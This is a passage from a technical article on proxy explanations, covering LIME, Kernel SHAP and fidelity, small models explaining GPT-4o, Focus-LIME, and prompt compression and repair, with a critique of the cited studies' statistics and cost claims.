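# Proxy explanations: when an explanation taken from one model is useful for another, and when it misleads

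## What a proxy explanation is and how its usefulness is tested

A proxy explanation is an account of one AI model's behavior obtained by examining a different model. Suppose a company keeps sending the same long prompt to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that outsiders can query but whose internals they cannot inspect. The prompt contains twenty solved examples, and the company pays for all of them on every call, so it wants to delete the ones that don't affect the answers. The usual way to find them is to query the model repeatedly with different pieces of the prompt removed. That takes about a thousand calls per explanation, which can cost more than a shorter prompt would save. The company therefore makes those calls to a small open model instead, finds which examples affect that model's answers, and deletes the others from the GPT-4o prompt. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement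 in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*.

GPT-4o is the target model, whose behaviour somebody wants to understand or improve. The small open model is the proxy model. If the company had paid for the thousand calls to GPT-4o, it would have had an oracle explanation, which is the same kind of explanation computed from the target itself.

Four kinds of model serve as proxies:

- A separately trained model, usually a smaller or more open one. The method in *RoPE-LIME* (2026) uses a small open model to work out which parts of a prompt mattered to text that a closed model wrote.
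- A global surrogate, meaning a simple, readable model fitted to imitate the target's outputs everywhere. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, approximated a classifier for bail decisions with a short set of if-then rules.
- A small training run. Developers train small models on candidate datasets and use the results to pick data for a large model, a practice that *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) examines.
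- A model that writes an account of another. The experiments in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) include language models prompted to score how much each sentence of a prompt mattered to another model's output.

### How LIME and Kernel SHAP work

The explanation in the prompt example is a feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a score indicating how much it contributed to the output. Two methods for computing these scores recur throughout the literature on proxies, and both require only query access to a model.

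The older one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). For a piece of text, it works as follows.

1. Make many perturbed copies of the text, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Send every copy to the model and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, so that near-complete copies count most.
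4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which words are present, with a cap on how many words it may use.
5. Read off the coefficients. Each one is the score of a word.

The linear model from step 4 is a local surrogate, because it imitates the original model only near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. When they explained its prediction for one post, the influential words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion, a problem they could not have seen from the accuracy alone. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

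Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, keeps the perturb-and-fit procedure and changes the weights. LIME's weights are a rule of thumb. In Kernel SHAP, a copy that keeps $k$ of the $M$ words gets the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

which is infinite for the full text and for the empty one, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly at both ends. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients equal the Shapley values, a way of sharing out credit that comes from cooperative game theory. To get a word's Shapley value, add the words one at a time in every possible order, note how much the output moves when that word joins, and average the movements.

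Both methods require choosing how to represent a missing word. One can delete the word, replace it with a neutral token, or average over plausible replacements, and the scores may change with the choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them make assumptions of this kind.

### Fidelity, worked through on one sentence

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a target model $f$ returns the probability that the review "Slow but deeply moving" is positive. With no words, the model returns 0.45. "Slow" lowers the score by 0.20 and "moving" raises it by 0.20. "Deeply" adds another 0.20, but only when "moving" is also present, and "but" changes nothing. The full review scores 0.65 and is labeled positive because its score is above 0.50.

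Four words give sixteen copies, including the full sentence and the empty one. Kernel SHAP weights a copy with one or three words at 1/4 and a copy with two words at 1/8. The fit produces this surrogate, in which each word stands for 1 if present and 0 if absent:

$$g = 0.45 - 0.20\,\text{slow} + 0\,\text{but} + 0.10\,\text{deeply} + 0.30\,\text{moving}$$

"Moving" gets 0.30 because it contributes 0.20 when it is added before "deeply" and 0.40 when it is added after, and the two orders are equally common. "Deeply" contributes either nothing or 0.20, so it gets 0.10. The infinite weights keep the surrogate's score for the full sentence at 0.65. If all sixteen copies counted equally instead, the word scores would stay the same, but the constant would fall to 0.40 and the surrogate would give the full sentence 0.60.

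How good is this surrogate? The standard measure is fidelity, the average agreement between $f$ and $g$ over perturbed inputs $z$ drawn from a neighbourhood $D(x)$ of the original input $x$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(x)}\big[\,\text{agreement}(f(z), g(z))\,\big]$$

Liu and colleagues count agreement as 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they differ. Each row of the table covers two copies, one with "but" and one without.

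| Words kept | Target $f$ | Surrogate $g$ | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow, deeply, moving | 0.65 | 0.65 | yes |
| deeply, moving | 0.85 | 0.85 | yes |
| slow, moving | 0.45 | 0.55 | no |
| moving | 0.65 | 0.75 | yes |
| slow, deeply | 0.25 | 0.35 | yes |
| deeply | 0.45 | 0.55 | no |
| slow | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| none | 0.45 | 0.45 | yes |

The labels match on 12 of the 16 copies, so the fidelity is 0.75. This is an oracle explanation, since the surrogate came from the target's own outputs.

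For a proxy explanation, one fits the surrogate to the proxy's outputs and then compares its predictions with the target's outputs. Suppose "deeply" has no effect on the small model, whose surrogate is $g' = 0.40 - 0.20\,\text{slow} + 0.40\,\text{moving}$. This surrogate gets the target's label wrong only for "slow moving" and "slow but moving", so it matches on 14 of 16 copies, a fidelity of 0.875, which is higher than the oracle's. But someone who trimmed the sentence using the proxy's scores would delete "deeply" as useless, and the target's label would flip from positive to negative. Fidelity can be high despite this error because it averages over many copies, while the effect of an edit depends on only one.

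Average fidelity also depends on which inputs are included. For a global surrogate, the average is normally taken over a dataset, and for a local surrogate, over inputs close to the one being explained. If one answer is much more common than the rest, a surrogate that always gives that answer will score well. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists computing fidelity separately for each class as a remedy.

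### The same answers for different reasons

High fidelity is easy to mistake for faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Even with only two features, an explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful.

In a hypothetical example, Model A approves loan applicants with a high income, and Model B approves applicants who own a home. In the lender's records, every high earner owns a home and nobody else does, so the two models agree on every record. The rule "approve homeowners" therefore has a fidelity of 1.0 on those records as an explanation of Model A, but it is false. Model A would still refuse a low earner who bought a home because of that explanation.

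Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still misrepresent which features a model uses, so it is possible to build explanations that deceive. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes a similar objection to surrogates in general, and adds that a surrogate that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the model. That seems right for a bail decision but is too strict for prompt trimming, where the user can run the shortened prompt and check whether the answers are still good.

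Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the confusion to an assumption that evaluators seldom state, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The lending models violate this assumption. Perturbation helps because Model A and Model B give different predictions when income changes and home ownership does not, so a fidelity score computed on such altered records would expose the false rule. But even agreement on every possible input would not show how each model arrives at its answers.

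Usefulness also does not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who see the highlights learn when to rely on the model and do better at their task, although the highlights have no bearing on how the model reached its answer. A proxy explanation can likewise be useful for tasks such as debugging or choosing data without accurately describing the target model.

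A surrogate can also imitate a model closely without capturing what makes the model perform well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical quantities. In several cases, the surrogate closely matched its network's outputs but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Random and oracle baselines

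A score of 0.75 means little without knowing the range of possible scores. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, studied a common test that deletes features in order of their attributed importance and measures how much the output changes. On one dataset, the highest score that any ordering could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first model but poor for the second. A test of a proxy explanation therefore needs two reference scores, one at the bottom of the possible range and one near the top.

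The lowest baseline is a random explanation put through the same test. If most of the twenty examples in a prompt are redundant, deleting ten at random may do no harm, so a proxy explanation that also removes ten harmlessly has added nothing. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use a stricter control. They keep all the effect sizes in an explanation but shuffle which feature values they belong to, so that only the information is lost. A sound metric should then give a much worse score. When they compared six metrics on damaged explanations, an established metric called infidelity failed on a shuffled explanation, and two others, complexity and sparseness, rated the damaged explanations better than the intact ones. Tests used on image classifiers can have the same weakness. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability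 Methods* (2025), one existing test could not clearly distinguish random pixels from real attributions on any of the classifiers except a vision transformer.

The oracle explanation, made from the target itself with the same method and the same number of queries, goes near the top. The difference between oracle and proxy measures how much worse the explanation gets when it comes from another model. The oracle can also be wrong, so this difference does not measure how far the proxy is from the truth. When Liu and colleagues fitted LIME to GPT-4o's own outputs on high-school chemistry questions, the surrogate matched only 80.4% of those outputs. Different attribution methods also disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5, so a target may have several oracle explanations that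 conflict.

In special cases, an explanation can be checked against a known answer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. There is no such assurance for larger models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds when a feature changes. For illustration, suppose a model scores "not bad" at 0.80, "bad" at 0.10, "not" at 0.30 and an empty text at 0.60. Adding "bad" first changes the score by −0.50, and adding it second changes the score by +0.50. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, which is zero, even though deleting "bad" from "not bad" drops the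 score from 0.80 to 0.30. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the end task first, because querying the model directly about that task can work better than an attribution.

A proxy explanation can thus beat the random baseline or come close to the oracle without doing both. Suppose, with invented figures again, that random deletion shortens a prompt by 30%, a proxy explanation by 45% and the oracle by 75%. The proxy is worth using if it is easy to produce, but it covers only a third of the distance from random to oracle. Now suppose the three figures are 85%, 88% and 89%. The proxy reaches 99% of the oracle's result, but random deletion already reaches 96%. The margin over random matters most to someone who only wants a shorter prompt, while the comparison with the oracle matters more to someone deciding whether to produce the target's own explanation. Anyone who wants to state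 what the target relies on needs evidence of faithfulness, which neither baseline provides.

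## Small language models used to explain GPT-4o

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model small enough to run on a home graphics card could stand in for GPT-4o in LIME and Kernel SHAP. They report that the small models' explanations keep more than 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own explanations and cost 90.5% less. On exam questions, the fidelity figure excludes every input on which the two models give different answers. The cost figure excludes the cost of running the small model.

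### The experiment

The study covered twelve language models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The five smallest, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, were the candidate proxies for the other seven. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while Qwen 2.5 7B cost $0.07.

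Liu and colleagues used three main tasks:

- The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), with 2,210 sentences to label as positive or negative.
- Five high-school subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, with 1,321 questions on chemistry, computer science, microeconomics, psychology and world history.
- Natural Questions, a Google dataset, from which they took 200 questions that call for a short written answer.

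Every explanation used 1,000 perturbed copies of the input. For the first two tasks, the researchers explained the probability the model gave each allowed answer. Natural Questions has written answers with no fixed list of labels, so they turned each answer into a vector and measured its similarity to the model's answer to the original question. They report accuracy for this task too, but their definition doesn't specify how close two similarity scores must be to count as a match.

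### Two checks on the proxy

Even similar models behave differently on some inputs, so Liu and colleagues screen a proxy once per task before using it.

1. Draw an input on which GPT-4o and the proxy give the same answer.
2. Produce an explanation from each model and measure its fidelity to GPT-4o. This gives $q_{\text{proxy}}$ and $q_{\text{oracle}}$.
3. Compute the difference $d = q_{\text{proxy}} - \tau\,q_{\text{oracle}}$, with $\tau = 0.9$. It is positive when the proxy explanation reaches at least 90% of the oracle's fidelity.
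4. Compute a 95% confidence interval for the mean of $d$ over the $n$ inputs drawn so far:

$$\bar d \;\pm\; t_{n-1,\,0.975}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

5. Accept the proxy if the whole interval lies above zero, and reject it if the whole interval lies below. Otherwise draw another input. If 50 inputs bring no decision, reject the proxy.

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, and $t$ is a multiplier that shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the first four inputs give differences of 0.03, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.07. Their mean is 0.04 and the interval runs from −0.001 to 0.081, so the test continues. A fifth difference of 0.04 leaves the mean unchanged but narrows the interval to between 0.012 and 0.068, so the proxy passes.

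Once a proxy is accepted, the user compares its answer with GPT-4o's on each new input. If the answers match, the user takes the proxy's explanation; otherwise, the user generates the oracle explanation. The comparison needs one call to GPT-4o, while an oracle explanation needs a thousand.

The task-level test uses average fidelity, so a proxy can pass it while explaining some inputs badly. Suppose the oracle has a fidelity of 0.90 on every input, and the proxy matches it on nine inputs out of ten but has a fidelity of 0.45 on the tenth. The mean difference is 0.045, so with enough data the proxy passes. The user cannot tell which explanation is bad unless the two models also answer that input differently.

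A matching answer also doesn't show that the two models respond to the same words. The per-input check compares their answers only on the intact input, while a LIME explanation describes how a model's output changes when words are removed. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random will match GPT-4o and pass the check a quarter of the time.

### How closely the proxies matched

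The table shows the fidelity, in percent, of LIME explanations of GPT-4o. It includes three more datasets that Liu and colleagues used to test whether the results generalized.

| Dataset | Explained with Qwen 2.5 7B | Explained with Qwen 2.5 14B | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 89.6 | 86.4 | 91.7 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 80.8 | 82.2 | 88.0 |
| Natural Questions | 89.4 | 91.5 | 97.7 |
| Large Movie Review | 70.9 | 73.5 | 78.4 |
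| Fake News | 78.3 | 80.2 | 84.0 |
| Web Questions | 84.3 | 85.2 | 90.1 |

The "over 90%" in the paper's abstract is the small model's score divided by the oracle's score in the last column. On movie reviews, the 7B model's explanations predicted GPT-4o's label for only 70.9% of the perturbed copies, which is 90.4% of the oracle's score. On SST, the ratio is 97.7%.

Larger proxies usually did slightly better, though not on SST. The loss is about as large when GPT-4o is the proxy for a smaller model. On MMLU, GPT-4o's explanations predicted Qwen 7B's outputs 79.3% of the time, against 89.7% for Qwen 7B's own explanations. So some of the loss probably comes from differences between the two models, regardless of which is stronger.

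The two scores in the MMLU row cover different sets of questions. The 80.8% covers only those on which both models gave the same answer, as the paper's appendix tables show, while the oracle's 88.0% covers all of them. Over all questions, the average for Qwen 7B is 75.3%, or 86% of the oracle's score, which is below the 90% bar. If the questions on which the models agree are also easier to explain, the oracle would score higher on them and the real gap would be wider than 7.2 points.

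Liu and colleagues' fidelity tables also have no row for a surrogate that ignores the words and always predicts GPT-4o's original answer. The per-input check makes this baseline more important, because it selects the inputs on which the proxy's usual answer matches GPT-4o's. Without the baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the 80.8% comes from identifying which words matter.

### High-school chemistry

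Chemistry was the subject on which small proxies did worst. These are the LIME fidelities for GPT-4o, in percent:

| Model used for the explanation | All questions | Questions with the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.9 | 70.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.6 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 67.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.6 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o (oracle) | 80.4 | 80.4 |

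Across all questions, explanations taken from the smallest model, Qwen 0.5B, were wrong about GPT-4o's answers on half of the perturbed copies. LIME still explained Qwen 0.5B itself well, predicting its chemistry answers with 88.4% fidelity, which was higher than LIME's fidelity for GPT-4o.

Dropping the questions that the proxy and GPT-4o answer differently raises the score of the smallest model, Qwen 0.5B, by 20 points and that of the 72B model by 8. Even then, Qwen 0.5B reaches only 86% of the oracle's score, give or take 6 points. The 72B model comes within half a point of the oracle, but at $0.56 per million input tokens it costs eight times as much as the 7B model.

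Liu and colleagues suggest that natural-science questions require exact computation, so small differences in ability make two models respond differently to the same change in wording. They think social-science questions depend more on general comprehension, where models behave more alike. The results before the filter, in the left-hand column, fit this well. Qwen 7B reaches 73% of the oracle in chemistry and at least 85% in each of the other four subjects.

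A gap in ability explains the rest of the data less well. GPT-4o's own explanations are also worse in chemistry than in world history (80.4% against 96.8%), and a gap in ability can't be the cause there because no second model is involved. A likelier reason is that a linear surrogate approximates calculations poorly, since removing one number can change the whole result. Chemistry also no longer stands out once the filter is applied. Qwen 7B then reaches 91% of the oracle in chemistry, 95% in computer science and 88% in world history, which is supposed to be the easier subject.

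The Kernel SHAP results show that the oracle can be an unreliable benchmark. On chemistry questions with matching answers, Qwen 0.5B scores 73.4% and the oracle 71.4%. This must be partly because the two scores cover different questions, since Qwen scores only 51.2% over all questions. But in computer science, GPT-4o mini's explanations score higher than GPT-4o's own even on the full set, 73.3% to 68.2%. The margins of error overlap, so this may be chance. Even so, a proxy can reach "90% of the oracle" partly because the oracle is poor.

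### How far to trust the screening

Liu and colleagues tested the task-level screening by comparing its decisions with each proxy's actual fidelity. Precision is the share of accepted proxies that were faithful enough, and recall is the share of faithful enough proxies that the screening accepted.

| | SST | MMLU | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, precision | 100.0% | 99.4% | 94.1% |
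| LIME, recall | 80.2% | 77.6% | 76.1% |
| Kernel SHAP, precision | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Kernel SHAP, recall | 96.3% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

The few proxies accepted in error still averaged more than 89% of the oracle's fidelity, just below the threshold. Low recall matters less, because a user who wrongly rejects one good proxy can try another. The higher recall for Kernel SHAP may again be partly due to a weaker oracle. Across the five MMLU subjects, the oracle's fidelity for GPT-4o averages 77.3% with Kernel SHAP and 88.0% with LIME, so a proxy needs less fidelity to be accepted with Kernel SHAP.

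The test has a statistical flaw. A 95% confidence interval has its stated coverage if it is computed once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues recompute the interval after every input and stop as soon as it is entirely above zero, and they describe no correction for the repeated checks. Each check is another chance for random variation to push the interval above zero.

The effect of repeated checking can be calculated for an idealized case in which the differences follow a normal distribution with a known spread. Suppose a proxy's true mean difference is just below zero, so it should fail. Checking the interval once would wrongly accept this proxy 2.5% of the time. If the interval is checked after each of 50 inputs, it excludes zero at some point in about 32% of runs, a standard result for repeated significance tests. The proxy passes in half of those runs, so the error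 rate is about 16%. A confidence sequence, a wider interval that stays valid however often it is checked, would solve the problem but need more GPT-4o queries.

High precision does not refute this, because precision depends on how many of the candidates were good. In the filtered Kernel SHAP results for chemistry, all eleven other models exceed 90% of GPT-4o's oracle score, so a test that accepted everything would have had perfect precision. Still, the practical harm seems small. Repeated looks cause errors mainly for proxies close to the threshold, and accepting a proxy at 89% when the threshold is 90% does little harm. But they do undermine the claim of 95% confidence. In an earlier preprint, Liu and colleagues gave the level as 99% but reported the same recall and the same average precision, so it is unclear which level produced the results.

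### What the savings depend on

Liu and colleagues define the saving through a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{cost of explaining every input with the target}}{\text{proxy explanations} + \text{target explanations where answers differ} + \text{screening}}$$

A ratio of 10 means a saving of 90%. They give three versions of it. One counts the proxy's computation as free because the user runs it locally. Another takes the proxy that saves the most at API prices, meaning what a provider charges for access, and the last averages over all the proxies that passed the screening. Converting each ratio into a saving, and averaging over the three tasks and both explanation methods, gives these figures:

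| Target | Local proxy, counted as free | Best proxy at API prices | Average proxy at API prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 87.4% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2% | 74.9% | 60.5% |

The headline figure of 90.5% is therefore the one calculated as if computation were free. This makes little difference for GPT-4o, because the small models are so cheap by comparison. It makes a large difference for GPT-4o mini, which cost $0.15 per million input tokens, because a proxy saves much less when the target model is also cheap.

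The saving also depends on the task. On MMLU, the saving for GPT-4o is 82% with a free proxy and 71% with an average one at API prices. With the free proxy, the user still pays 18% of the full GPT-4o bill, for screening and for the questions on which the models disagree. In chemistry, a user who follows the procedure never receives the explanations that score 49.5%, but has to pay GPT-4o prices to avoid them.

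Screening has a fixed cost, which can cancel the savings on small jobs. The test needs a thousand GPT-4o queries per input and may use up to 50 inputs. Screening all 50 would cost as much as explaining them directly, which Liu and colleagues put at more than $100 for a validation set of that size in prompt trimming. The method saves money when the dataset is much larger than the screening sample, when the test stops early, or when the user can try several proxies against the same stored GPT-4o outputs, as the researchers did.

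On Natural Questions the test must have stopped very early. The best ratio for GPT-4o with LIME is 25.3, which leaves a budget of about eight GPT-4o explanations for 200 questions, covering both screening and disagreements. This keeps the cost low, but a decision about 200 questions rested on a handful of them, with the interval checked after each one.

### Do language models behave alike?

Explanations from small models might apply to GPT-4o because language models tend to behave similarly on similar inputs, which Liu and colleagues call homogeneity. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is among the studies they cite for this. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They turned the responses into vectors and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means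 identical. Responses from two different models had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 at 0.81. Responses paired at random scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Random pairs mostly answer different requests, so they would differ even if every model were highly original. Jiang and colleagues now describe them as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, roughly the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

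Some of the effect remained. In the original study, pairs of responses to the same request exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. It is still unknown whether models' answers are more alike than people's, because there is no reliable set of human answers to compare them with. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

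Exam questions are closer to what Liu and colleagues tested, and there is better evidence that models share mistakes on them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often agree when both are wrong, and more often if they share a developer or an architecture, are similar in size, or are both accurate. This is a problem for the choice of proxy, because a small Qwen model and GPT-4o come from different developers and differ widely in accuracy, so they are the kind of pair whose mistakes should overlap least.

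All these studies compare how models answer intact prompts, but a proxy explanation requires that the two models' answers change in the same way when words are removed. The cross-model fidelity scores are the only direct test of this here, and they support it much better for sentiment than for chemistry.

### Using the proxy only to narrow the search

In *Focus-LIME*, the same four researchers (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) propose a more cautious role for the proxy. It selects which part of a document to focus on, and the explanation comes from the target. They write that replacing the target entirely "inherently risks the unfaithfulness of the explanations", and they cite their own earlier method as one example.

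Focus-LIME is meant for long documents, where LIME's word scores become unreliable. A thousand perturbed copies of a 6,000-word contract are far too few to isolate the effect of each word. Focus-LIME addresses this problem in two stages.

1. The proxy runs LIME on whole paragraphs and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It then does the same for the sentences within them, and continues until only a short stretch of text is left.
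2. The target receives copies of the full document in which only the words of that stretch vary, each with a 50% chance of staying. The rest of the document remains in place. LIME's usual linear fit then gives the word scores.

Liu and colleagues tested this on yes/no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. They scored each explanation with a deletion test, in which they removed its top-ranked words, from the top 1 to the top 100, and averaged the drop in the target's probability for its original answer. Their proxies had around 30 billion parameters, more than those in the earlier study.

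| Explanation of GPT-4o | Contracts | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME on GPT-4o, 1,000 copies | 0 | 0 |
| LIME on the proxy alone, 10,000 copies | 0 | 0 |
| Focus-LIME with Qwen3-30B-A3B as proxy | 0.481 | 0.287 |
| Focus-LIME without a proxy | 0.489 | 0.291 |

In the last row, GPT-4o apparently did the narrowing, which takes many more GPT-4o queries. Using a proxy for the narrowing barely reduced quality. GPT-4o's own word-level explanation was useless on these documents, and so was the proxy's, even though it used ten times as many copies. The zeros therefore show that plain LIME cannot handle texts of this length. They are not evidence that the proxy and GPT-4o rely on different words.

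Another of the paper's experiments, on movie reviews, is less convincing. Narrowing raised the deletion score by 11.4% on average, but the researchers tried a series of ever-smaller stretches and reported the best one against the full text. The best of several attempts will tend to look like an improvement even if narrowing does nothing.

Focus-LIME removes the main weakness of a pure proxy explanation, since every score in the final result reflects GPT-4o's own behavior. The remaining risk is that the proxy discards a clause GPT-4o relies on. That clause then stays fixed in every copy and never receives a score. A comparison with the passages lawyers had marked as relevant in the contracts offers some reassurance. When the researchers took twice as many top-ranked words as the lawyers had marked, they recovered 91% of the marked text. But the lawyers marked what a reader should rely on,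 and GPT-4o may have relied on something else. With a few extra queries, a user could test for this by deleting some of the discarded paragraphs and checking whether GPT-4o's answer changes.

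## Small-model explanations used to shorten and repair prompts

Fidelity matters to someone who wants a cheaper or more accurate prompt only if it helps produce one. Liu and colleagues therefore also used explanations from small Qwen 2.5 models, chosen by their screening method, to edit prompts for GPT-4o. In the first experiment they deleted solved examples that contributed little, and in the second they deleted examples that lowered accuracy. Deletion guided by the proxy explanations beat random deletion in both, by about two thirds of the oracle's margin in the first and almost all of it in the second.

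### Shortening prompts

The first experiment used the five MMLU subjects and three other benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage), GSM8K (grade-school math) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

1. Treat each solved example in the prompt as one feature, and score the examples with Kernel SHAP using the proxy.
2. Delete the example with the lowest score, then the next lowest, and so on.
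3. Stop before GPT-4o's accuracy falls below 90% of its accuracy with the full prompt.
4. Record the share of examples deleted, called the compression ratio.

Every version, including the oracle, uses GPT-4o's real accuracy to decide when to stop, so a bad explanation shortens the prompt less than it could but doesn't ruin it. The comparison also includes LLMLingua, a compression method that uses a small language model. The table shows compression ratios in percent, averaged over 15 runs. The last column, calculated from the others, is the proxy's gain over random deletion as a share of the oracle's gain.

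| Task | Random | LLMLingua | Proxy | Oracle | Share of oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 29.0 | 38.7 | 41.0 | 49.2 | 59% |
| Computer science | 35.6 | 38.3 | 43.0 | 50.2 | 51% |
| Microeconomics | 59.8 | 62.5 | 67.6 | 72.8 | 60% |
| Psychology | 61.0 | 66.1 | 69.8 | 72.8 | 75% |
| World history | 43.4 | 46.3 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 63% |
| HellaSwag | 58.8 | 62.7 | 70.1 | 75.5 | 68% |
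| GSM8K | 25.3 | 28.9 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 86% |
| PIQA | 54.3 | 58.7 | 64.5 | 69.2 | 68% |

Liu and colleagues report that the proxy reaches 91.3% of the oracle's performance. To get this figure, they divide the proxy's ratio by the oracle's on each task and average the results. By the same measure, random deletion reaches 75%, because many of the examples are redundant and GPT-4o does nearly as well without them. The last column subtracts what random deletion achieves. For chemistry:

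$$\frac{41.0 - 29.0}{49.2 - 29.0} = \frac{12.0}{20.2} \approx 59\%$$

On average over the eight tasks, 66% of the benefit of knowing which examples matter remains when that knowledge comes from a smaller model. The 91.3% figure is the user's total compression as a share of the oracle's.

The proxy is still better value for money. On a prompt with twenty examples, the average ratios leave about eleven examples after random deletion, nine with the proxy and eight with the oracle. If an example is 100 tokens long, the oracle's one extra deletion saves $0.00025 per call at GPT-4o's price. Explaining 50 inputs with the oracle costs more than $100, so it would take about 400,000 calls to recover the expense. Screening the proxy also costs money, but usually less.

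The stopping rule allows some loss of accuracy, although the paper's introduction says the compression happens "without performance loss". If GPT-4o gets 90% of questions right with the full prompt, it may get only 81% right with the shortened one. The researchers also give no margins of error, so small differences, such as the 1.7 points between proxy and oracle on GSM8K, could be due to chance. The proxy's relatively good result on GSM8K is surprising, because the researchers suggest that small and large models diverge most on exact calculation.

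### Removing poisoned examples

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues added harmful examples to prompts until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%. They then deleted every example with a negative score, meaning that the explanation counted it as evidence against the model's prediction. GPT-4o's accuracy after the deletions, in percent, was:

| Task | Random deletion | Proxy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
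| SST | 87.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| HellaSwag | 88.4 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| PIQA | 79.6 | 90.7 | 91.5 |

The proxy achieves 93% to 97% of the oracle's gain over random deletion. The researchers don't report GPT-4o's accuracy before the poisoning, so it is unclear how close either explanation came to a full repair.

One likely reason the proxy did so much better here than in compression is that bad examples are an easy case, though the experiment did not test this. If a prompt labels a glowing review as negative, that example will mislead almost any competent model, and a small model's explanation can reveal it. Which of several correct examples can be removed from a GPT-4o prompt depends more on what GPT-4o has already learned. This explanation assumes that the poisoned examples were visibly wrong, since Liu and colleagues don't describe what they contained.

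A test in *DETAIL* (2024) fits this account. The method treats the examples in a prompt as a small training set. It takes a model's internal representation of each example, fits a regression from those representations to the labels, and calculates how strongly each example influences the fit. An example with a wrong label tends to get a high influence score because it conflicts with the others. The researchers computed the scores with Vicuna-7B, an open model, and used them to move the most suspect examples to the front of the prompt.

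When three labels in the prompt were wrong, reordering the examples raised Vicuna's accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 points on three datasets, and the same scores raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.2 to 3.2 points. When all the labels were correct, reordering still helped Vicuna by 1.4 to 2.4 points, but its effect on GPT-3.5 ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.8. The scores therefore gave GPT-3.5 useful information about wrong labels but not about how best to order good examples. The researchers attribute this to GPT-3.5 being less sensitive to order, which would leave little to gain from any reordering.

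Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, found another sign that proxies pick up what matters for the task. They scored each sentence of a document by how much the probability of the target's answer fell when that sentence was removed:

$$\text{score}(s_i) = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus s_i)$$

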